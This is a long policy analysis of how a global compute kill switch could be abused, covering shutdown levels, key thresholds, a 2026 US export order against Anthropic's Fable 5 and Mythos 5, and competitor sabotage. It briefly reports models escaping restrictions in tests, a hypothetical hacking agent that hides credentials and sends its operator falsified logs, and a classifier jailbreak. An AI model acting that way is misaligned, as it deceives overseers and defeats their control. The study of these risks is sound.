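# Preventing abuse of a global compute kill switch: government misuse, sabotage of competitors, infiltration and safeguards

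## What a compute kill switch is and where it could act

A compute kill switch is any mechanism that lets an authority stop or slow artificial intelligence (AI) chips that others operate. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A global switch would reach chips in many countries. None exists today, but researchers have published proposals for one, and politicians in the United Kingdom and the United States have debated national versions.

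Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses these systems to introduce the AI version. A refinery company, however, runs its own shutdown system and loses money whenever the system trips, so it has little reason to trip it falsely. A compute kill switch gives the decision to someone else, possibly a foreign government or a rival, who may profit from the shutdown.

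### Chips, data centres and compute

Most current AI models are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly passing data through the network and adjusting them to reduce its errors. Running the finished model for users, called inference or serving, takes a much smaller calculation for each request. Both consist of simple arithmetic on an enormous scale. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began doing that arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed for drawing images (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A large training run now often uses thousands of specialised chips wired into a single cluster inside a data centre, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and network connections.

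Data and algorithms, the other two technical inputs to AI, are easy to copy and hard to take back. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make them a good point of control:

- Compute is detectable, because large clusters draw a great deal of power and fill large buildings.
- It is excludable: an owner can physically keep someone from using a chip, which is far harder to do with a published algorithm.
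- It is quantifiable, so a regulator can write a rule in numbers and check it.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

The concentration of chip production matters most for a global switch. If a few firms make nearly all the chips, a mechanism they build in before sale would reach data centres everywhere, including in countries whose governments never agreed to it.

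All four properties help an abuser as well as a regulator. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. They recommend excluding small-scale computing, using such controls only where a risk justifies acting in advance, and surrounding every control with substantive and procedural safeguards. They concede that some dangerous models need little compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. A switch aimed at large clusters therefore covers less of the danger over time, but its potential for abuse does not shrink.

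The argument for a kill switch is that a developer might be unable or unwilling to stop its own system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, lists four dangers that might call for a halt: AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, an arms race that ends in war, and an extreme concentration of power. Events in 2026 made the first of these less hypothetical. Arab 48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026), a news report in Arabic, mentions models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got past their restrictions during tests and took part in hacking. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026)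 that a company with a working switch may still hesitate to use it, because shutting a system down means losing money and falling behind its competitors.

### Where a shutdown can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort possible shutdowns by level, from the hardware up to the software through which a model acts. They call whoever has technical control at a level the intervention owner, which is often neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Each level offers both narrow and broad actions. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a 2026 study from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues arrange a similar set of actions as a ladder of six rungs, and identify who controls each rung and why it might fail. Together, the two accounts cover the options in the United States fairly completely.

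The chip itself is the deepest level. Whoever runs the machine controls the chip today, but a manufacturer could build in a mechanism that lets someone else control it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described one to Hall in which the chip operates only if it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Such a switch would work within about a minute, anywhere in the world, without the cooperation of the people in the building. It could in principle stop a single chip. Doing so would also end whatever that chip was doing, and in a training cluster, where thousands of chips depend on one another's results, stopping a few can stall the rest.

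The next level up is the data centre operator, or the cloud provider that rents out chips by the hour. A willing operator can act as fast as its staff can reach a console or a plug. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer told Hall. Unplugging one rack may affect only a single customer, while unplugging a whole building may cut off hundreds who have nothing to do with the emergency. Colgan and colleagues note that the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or itself compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it would cause delay.

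Utilities and grid operators can cut a facility's power, which shuts down every machine in it along with the cooling. Colgan and colleagues make this the last step because it is the least precise and most costly.

A shutdown can also act on the network, through the transit companies that carry internet traffic over long distances, the exchanges where networks meet, and the colocation operators who rent space for other firms' machines. It can block a single internet address, which takes little effort, or sever links between many. Cutting a facility off completely means reaching many private companies. Colgan and colleagues warn that a single missed path can defeat the attempt and that the legal powers for compelling it are ill-suited, untested, or both. Isolation stops an AI system from attacking a hospital, but the chips keep running, so a training run inside the building can continue.

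A developer can cut off access to its model without shutting down any chips. Most customers use a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to it, and the developer can close one account or withdraw the model entirely. When the model runs on the developer's own machines, this is usually the quickest and narrowest remedy. It cannot stop copies running on hardware that the developer does not control.

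No level suits every emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues say that a criminal misusing a commercial model calls for a blocked address or a closed account, whereas an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may call for several broader actions at once. They want whoever issues an order to ask where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify the result. They offer these as operational questions, but the second can also help identify abuse. An authority that shuts down a competitor's entire data centre when closing one account would have been enough is either acting in great haste or pursuing some other aim, and it should have to show which.

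### Why cutting the power is slow

Colgan and colleagues find that if US officials concluded that an AI system had escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state authorities could currently cut its power both lawfully and fast enough. The realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Disconnecting the system from the grid, which is how people commonly picture a kill switch, is at best a weak backstop.

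They examine a case of moderate severity, because in a civilisational emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates login credentials that nobody has listed. It also sends its operator falsified logs. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or the machines, and revoking the known credentials leaves the unknown ones working. The milder measures therefore fail, and cutting the electricity supply becomes an option to consider.

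At that point the authorities must first find the right building. That is harder than finding a training cluster, because serving a model takes far less compute and the candidate sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. They must then settle who has the legal power to give the order and who must carry it out, and US law leaves much of this uncertain. Cutting the grid supply may not stop the machines either. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Awesome Capital's *Data center shutdowns spark grid stability fears* (2026), a blog post and so a weak source, reports that about 40 data centres in Virginia switched abruptly to backup generators in February 2025 after a fault on a high-voltage line. The generators would work the same way if a government ordered the power cut.

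The study covers only US domestic law and is presented as a diagnosis, without a proposed remedy. It also excludes the hardest case, an agent that can copy itself to other machines faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. Within those limits the finding is strong, because it doesn't depend on how clever the AI system is. Locating the site, establishing legal authority and waiting for the generators to run out would also slow an order against ordinary software. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

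The delays caused by court hearings and diesel generators also help prevent abuse. They slow down a minister who wants to shut down an opponent's data centre under a false pretext, and they give the owner time to object. A chip-level switch that worked in a minute would remove those delays for honest and dishonest orders alike, so anyone who proposes one has to add deliberate checks to replace these accidental ones.

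### The global proposals and the present state of things

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest proposal for a worldwide mechanism, called the Compute Pause Button. One of the paper's authors founded the campaign group PauseAI. The mechanism is meant to prevent very large training runs, so it is closer to a standing limit than to an emergency stop. It has three parts. Technical controls on the hardware would cap the amount of calculation or shut down clusters that exceed a limit. A global registry would trace chips from the factory to the buyer. Regulation would include export controls, production quotas and licences. Each part needs someone to set the rules, someone to enforce them and someone to verify compliance.

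The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The figures that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite from regulatory proposals include a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that capacity, running at its full rated speed, would reach the ceiling in 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters run below their rated speed and would take longer, but an authority might still have little time to stop a forbidden run after noticing it. Because algorithms improve, Al Ramiah and colleagues also want regulators to be able to revise the limits quickly. This makes technical sense, but it gives regulators a good deal of discretion, and they could use it to set a limit just below what a particular company's next model needs.

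Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that the political will or the technology is in place. Barnett and colleagues list the measures that a coordinated halt might need and grade the technology for each, where "high" means that no technological hurdle remains and "low" means that not even a working prototype exists. They give high grades to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and imposing controls at the data-centre level, including kill switches for chips. They give low grades to monitoring or restricting chips through mechanisms inside the hardware, and to verifying that new chips contain such mechanisms. Consolidating AI chips in a small number of declared data centres falls in between. The grades are preliminary estimates by three researchers who favour building the capacity to halt, so the low grades are more credible than the high ones.

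The measures that are ready depend on people on site, and so on the consent of the host country. No measure yet exists that would work without that consent, which is a problem for a global switch. In a separate appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is relatively straightforward. For a system that has spread to personal computers, they suggest only research into drastic measures, such as switching off parts of the electrical grid or disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and they do not claim that any of these would work. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" but a global one is almost impossible.

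National efforts have also made little progress. In the United States, a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was still in committee in mid-September 2026. In the United Kingdom, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, pressed for an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would give a minister a last-resort power to direct the shutdown of data centres in the country, according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* by ControlAI, a campaign group that worked on the text with Sobel. Computer Weekly reported that eleven MPs supported the amendment.

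On 11 September 2026 the UK government rejected the idea. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, adding that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). The amendment can still proceed through Parliament, according to Arab 48, but it is now less likely to become law. Critics also objected that investigators took months to discover some attacks by AI agents, by which time the break-ins were largely over. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought having a switch was better than having none and advised British politicians to focus on persuading the United States to slow development.

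The government is right that a switch covering one country leaves chips running in the rest of the world. But that is a reason to build a switch that covers more countries, and a dishonest order can destroy more when the switch has a wider reach.

### Signatures, keys and thresholds

Any remote shutdown needs a command path, which consists of everything between the decision and the chip, including the officials, their software, the networks and the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip). The chip must be able to distinguish genuine commands from forgeries, and digital signatures make that possible. An authority generates two large, mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. It uses the private key and the exact text of a message to compute a signature, which is a string of digits. Anyone with the public key can check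 that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and forging a signature without the private key would take an impractically long time on any existing computer. A manufacturer can therefore store the public key in every chip and program the chip to ignore commands that fail the check.

A signed command can be a stop order, which halts chips that otherwise keep running, or an expiring licence, a permission that chips must receive at intervals to keep working. Nitzberg's message every minute is a licence that expires very quickly. Either kind can also be used to throttle chips, slowing them down or disabling some functions while the rest keep working.

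If a single private key controls the switch, anyone who holds, steals or seizes that key can command every chip that accepts its signature. The usual remedy is to divide the power to sign among n keyholders and require k of them to sign before a command is valid. Suppose that seven countries hold keys and five must sign a stop order. An abuser then has to persuade, coerce or hack five of them, and any three can block the order by refusing to sign. In general, k keyholders can issue a command and n − k + 1 can block one. For any given number of keyholders, raising k makes a false stop order harder to issue but a real one easier to block. If the seven countries required six signatures instead of five, two of them could veto a real emergency stop, rather than three.

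A valid signature shows only that someone applied a particular key to a particular message. The chip cannot verify whether the keyholder signed freely, believed the stated reason or knew that the key had been copied.

### Three kinds of abuse

The ways to turn a switch against its purpose fall into three groups, according to who acts and where they enter the command path.

| Kind of abuse | Who acts | By what route | For what gain |
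|---|---|---|---|
| Government misuse | A state with legal authority over the switch, or with influence over the body that runs it | A pretextual shutdown: an order on a stated safety ground that is not the real reason | Silencing opponents, putting pressure on another country, keeping control at home |
| Competitive sabotage | A company, or a state acting for its own industry | False or exaggerated safety reports, influence over rules and limits, the threat of a shutdown | Delaying a rival's model, winning its customers, gaining a lead |
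| Infiltration | An intelligence service, a criminal group or an insider | Secret influence over staff, stolen keys, altered software or firmware | Power to stop chips at a chosen moment, ransom, or blocking a genuine stop |

Government misuse, sabotage of competitors and infiltration can each end in capture, where a party gains control of the switch, or of the body that runs it, and uses it for its own ends. They can also combine, as when a government orders a shutdown on a pretext as a favour to a domestic company, or an intelligence service places an agent on the operating staff years before its government needs one. Distinguishing them is still useful, because a safeguard against one can be useless against another. For example, dividing the keys among seven countries hinders a government that wants to act alone, but not an intruder who alters the firmware so that the chips accept an eighth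 key.

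## When a government shuts down AI for its own ends

In June 2026 two of the world's most capable AI models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of a letter from the United States government. The order did not disable any chips, and people still disagree about whether it was an abuse, but it is the closest precedent for a state using a compute kill switch. Both sides have given detailed accounts of it.

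### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

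Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

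Accounts of the following day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down and citing only a "national security threat". The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the company disabled both models for everyone by about 10 pm. Its other models stayed available.

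### The legal basis

Lutnick used export control law, which governs sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country.

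The letter cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, said the department had never used this power before. The second, a regulation, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

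That regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for such a scope. It also finds a factual basis for the risk in the public record, given what the models can reportedly do.

A second doubt is whether using Fable 5 remotely counts as an "export". Users send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

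Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, considers the department's most likely reply, which is that access might amount to handing over the technology. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The essay responds that the same regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed export rule, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the human-readable source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

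Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the controls a week later. Until then, the order kept the models offline even though it rested on a contestable reading of the law.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the government's order the day after it was issued. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after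 Amodei refused.

Anthropic described something much smaller. In its 12 June statement, it said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic then tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

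Those tests come from an interested party, though there is some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

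The main disagreement is over how to measure the danger of a jailbreak. Officials judged it by what the model could do without its safeguards, and Anthropic by what the jailbreak had got the model to do. Both measures have drawbacks. Anthropic's requires waiting until someone demonstrates serious harm, or at least a serious capability. The officials' measure would justify a shutdown after any jailbreak, and Anthropic and many security experts hold that no current model can resist every one.

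Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published the best-known legal criticism, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), three days after the order and before the letter was public. He thought the government's legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. He argued that export law applies most clearly to model weights, but that a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the fault, and not ordinary users. He thought the government could arguably treat dangerous answers as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay later objected that the letter named the models, not their answers.

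Rozenshtein wrote that, on either theory, a ban on all foreign access had to be justified as a precaution against inadequate safeguards, and the parties disagreed about whether the safeguards were inadequate. He also objected that the order followed no standard. He argued that Congress must set the standards and the process if Washington wants to switch AI models on and off as national security assets. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Both sides therefore accepted that such a power should exist but disagreed about its use.

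### How access returned

Talks in Washington began that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the classifier also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It had also made promises that went well beyond this fix, including early government access to future models, a supply of computing power for government research, and notice of significant misuse. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick, in his letter, reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or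 Anthropic broke its commitments.

### What carries over to a switch on chips

The June order cut off access to two models. The machines that served them could keep running Anthropic's other models, the weights were intact, and service resumed within a day of the order ending. A stolen copy of Mythos 5 on someone else's hardware would have kept working during the order. A switch in the chips could stop that copy too, along with everything else running on those chips.

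A compute kill switch would also reach beyond its intended targets. The order to Anthropic was aimed at foreigners but also affected Americans, because the company couldn't tell them apart. Chips hold even less information about their users than Anthropic had, so an order against one user or one model would tend to shut down a whole cluster.

Once a government has used a switch, it can get much of what it wants by asking, even from companies that receive no order. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person familiar with the matter told Axios. Two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, held back the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

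The order in the June case went through Anthropic's staff, who could have refused it and faced the penalties, and who told the public about it within hours. With a chip-level switch, a signed command would go straight to the hardware without needing the cooperation of the company it hurts, and the company might not even learn who sent it.

### Weaponised interdependence

The United States could issue such an order because the developer was within its jurisdiction and customers all over the world depended on it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article in *International Security* by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, sets out the general theory. Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks tend to become centralised, whereas earlier writers on globalisation had often assumed that they spread power out and bind states to one another. A bank joining a payment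 system, for example, gains most by connecting where the other banks already are, so each new bank makes the busiest points busier. After some decades, most traffic passes through a few hubs.

A state that controls a hub can watch the traffic and learn what others are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace the financing of terrorism. In 2012, under American pressure and a European Union regulation, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

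To have these abilities, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority, not just a hub on its territory. Farrell and Newman use this to explain why the United States exploited its central position on the internet for surveillance but made much less use of it to cut others off. They argue that its laws and agencies suited surveillance but not cutting off access. The June order fits this part of the theory well. Anthropic's models had been under American jurisdiction from the start, but officials had now decided that an existing statute let them act.

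The theory counts against a global kill switch. SWIFT became a chokepoint as a by-product of convenience, whereas the designers of a kill switch would be creating a chokepoint on purpose. The switch would also produce the panopticon effect, because an authority that renews licences for chips learns where they are and how many are in use. That intelligence is valuable even if the authority never refuses a renewal.

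### Service cut off under sanctions

A 2025 dispute shows how a chokepoint works when a private company stands between the state and its target. In February, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigations of the United States and Israel. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The two reports are compatible, since the court remained a customer while Khan lost his account. Microsoft's statement does not make clear who decided to disconnect him.

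In the second case, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds about 49 per cent, in July 2025. Within days Microsoft suspended services that Nayara had paid for, including email. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court and argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by the end of July and said it was talking to the European Union about keeping them running.

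In neither case did a government publicly order Microsoft to turn off an email account. The governments threatened penalties for dealing with a listed party, and the company worked out what it had to do. Anthropic was in a similar position when it disabled its models for Americans whom the order did not mention. Companies facing large penalties tend to cut off too much, and the state that issued the threat can then say the excess was not its decision.

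A state can also deny supply instead of stopping a service. Export controls on chips prevent a buyer from getting new hardware but leave its existing chips running. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips concerns computing that customers rent over a network. Refusing a new rental denies supply, just as refusing a sale does. But if a customer's models already run on rented chips, losing access stops the work as surely as a stop order would, even though the chips keep running for someone else. When customers depend on rented computing, the state that governs the provider therefore has part of a kill switch without any new hardware.

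### The signs of a pretextual shutdown

Neither Microsoft case was a pretextual shutdown, because both governments stated their political aims openly. A compute kill switch would have a narrower mandate. If its rules allow shutdowns only for safety, a government that wants to punish a court or put pressure on an oil company must cite a danger that it does not believe in or does not much care about. Outsiders cannot know its motives directly, but they can compare what it did with what an authority would do if the stated danger were its real reason.

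Four signs suggest that an authority ordering a shutdown fears a particular danger. It shows its evidence to the public if possible, and otherwise to a court or a cleared reviewer. It acts the same way against any other system that poses the same danger. Its order covers the danger and as little else as possible. The order also states what would end the danger.

An honest order can fail any of these tests. Its evidence may be secret because publishing it would teach attackers the technique. A government may act on the first case it hears about and reach the others later. In an emergency, officials use whatever tool is available, and they may not yet understand the danger well enough to say when it will end. How much a failed test should count therefore depends on how often honest orders fail it too. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of pretextual orders and 60 per cent of honest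 emergency orders come without public evidence. Lack of public evidence then multiplies the odds of a pretext by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, a small shift. If 80 per cent of pretextual orders but only 20 per cent of honest ones single out one of several equally dangerous systems, unequal treatment multiplies the odds by four. Multiplying the two factors together would overstate the odds, because haste alone can make an honest order fail several tests at once.

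The test also gets easier with time. Haste explains a missing reason on the first evening much better than it does a month later.

### The June order measured by these signs

Within a week, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department most of the right questions about its order. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) requested the order's factual basis and the technical evaluations. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all the models against one standard, and what criteria would lead it to lift the order.

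The government presented its evidence for the order badly, though the evidence itself was somewhat better. The letter gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. But there was a written report, and it came from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. Security agencies had also worried about Mythos before. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the government's best argument, that when a dangerous capability might leak to foreigners, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That can justify sending a letter without details on a Friday evening, but the government must then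 settle the merits afterwards, and the tests that have since become public are mostly Anthropic's own.

Whether the government treated similar models consistently depends on which danger it was responding to. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. By that standard, only Anthropic's models posed the danger. If the danger was what the jailbreak had produced, several rival models were just as dangerous according to Anthropic's tests, yet the government did not restrict them. GDN Online carried a report, citing a US official, that the administration was unlikely to extend the restrictions to other companies. The limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June is some evidence of consistency, because it shows officials restraining a second developer. However, the government made a request to OpenAI before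 launch, while it gave Anthropic a binding order after launch.

The order's scope is the hardest part to defend. The stated risk concerned military intelligence services in a few countries, and Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, according to Axios. The order still shut out every ally, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the loss weakened their cyber defences. It also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, although the reported jailbreak was of Fable 5. The government can point out that the letter itself never barred Americans, but officials had demanded that afternoon that both models be taken down altogether, so the total shutdown gave them what they had asked for. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, offers a plausible explanation that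 doesn't require bad faith, which is that the government lacked proportionate remedies and was left with only blunt tools.

The letter applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Sacks said publicly that the restriction should go once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, and the government did lift it soon after the fix. This is probably the best evidence that the safety concern was real. However, Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials had at first insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer can provide. The conditions for lifting the order also included commitments about future models, which had nothing to do with the fault in this one.

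The government was also hostile to Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling it a supply chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to an American company. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the June order. "They screwed us," an administration official said of Anthropic in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But the anger was partly about safety, since the official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval.

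On balance, the record suggests that officials who already distrusted the company reacted hastily and far too broadly to a real report, rather than inventing a danger. This judgement rests largely on what happened after 12 June, especially the quick repair and withdrawal. A letter with no evidence, a worldwide scope and no end date would have looked the same that evening whether the officials were frightened or vindictive.

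## When a company uses a shutdown against a competitor

Amazon's researchers wrote the jailbreak report that led to the June order. Amazon stood to gain from a shutdown because it sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, but it also stood to lose because it had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. No public evidence suggests that it reported in bad faith. A competitor without such an investment would only have stood to gain.

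A firm could try to sabotage a competitor if it designs the chips, rents them out, works for the shutdown authority as a technical contractor, or supplies the incident reports and advice the authority acts on.

### When a competitor's shutdown pays

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the basic theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that raises a competitor's costs gains at once, even if the competitor stays in business, because the competitor sells less and the firm can raise its prices or sell more. If the firm instead tries to ruin the competitor by selling below cost, it loses money now and can only hope to recover it later. In their model of a large firm facing many small ones, the tactic of raising rivals' costs is profitable if it raises the price the large firm can get for its current output by more than it raises that firm's own average cost. This condition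 is easy to meet with an alarming incident report, which costs very little to write.

Suppose that firm B sells AI services worth R dollars a week and that a shutdown stops all of them for one week. Firm A, which caused the shutdown, picks up a share d of those sales during the week. After B returns, a share s of its sales stays with A for another T weeks. If A keeps a fraction m of each extra dollar after the cost of serving the new customers, its gain is

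G = m × R × (d + s × T).

Suppose company A causes a false shutdown that stops its competitor B's chips for a week. B normally sells $200 million a week. A takes 30 per cent of those sales during the shutdown and keeps 3 per cent for another 52 weeks, and half of what it takes in is profit. A earns $30 million during the shutdown (0.5 × 200 × 0.3) and $156 million from the customers who stay (0.5 × 200 × 0.03 × 52), for a total of $186 million. Most of the profit arrives after B's chips are running again, so lifting the shutdown quickly does not take it away. If investigators could prove A's part in only one case out of ten, a fine would have to exceed $1.86 billion to deter it, which is more than nine weeks of B's sales.

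These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on A having chips to spare. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). A company that is rationing service to its own customers can't take on many of a competitor's. Other firms would also get part of the gain without having done anything, so A gains most in a market with few sellers. But the formula leaves out what A could gain from delaying B's next model, which could be larger than everything else, and from the threat of a shutdown. If customers believe that B is likely to face one, some will move to A before anyone gives an order.

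### Chip designers and the Newag trains

A chip designer writes the firmware for its chips, and under a system of expiring licences it might issue the licences too. Some of its customers are also competitors, since several large cloud companies buy AI chips while designing their own. The designer could renew a competitor's licences late, or release an update that slows the chips that competitor has bought.

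In the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) explains that manufacturers who disable chips remotely normally do it through software, firmware or licence checks, without cutting the power. He finds no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged responding to an export-control violation by disabling chips already in use. The closest precedent for a manufacturer disabling its customers' equipment is an alleged case involving Polish trains.

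Newag, a Polish manufacturer, sold its Impuls electric trains to Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator. According to RailTarget, the trains need a major overhaul after a million kilometres, and an independent company, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the contract. In 2022, trains that SPS had taken in for service would not start, and its engineers could find no mechanical reason. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who spent two months reverse-engineering the software in the trains' control computers. They presented their findings publicly in December 2023.

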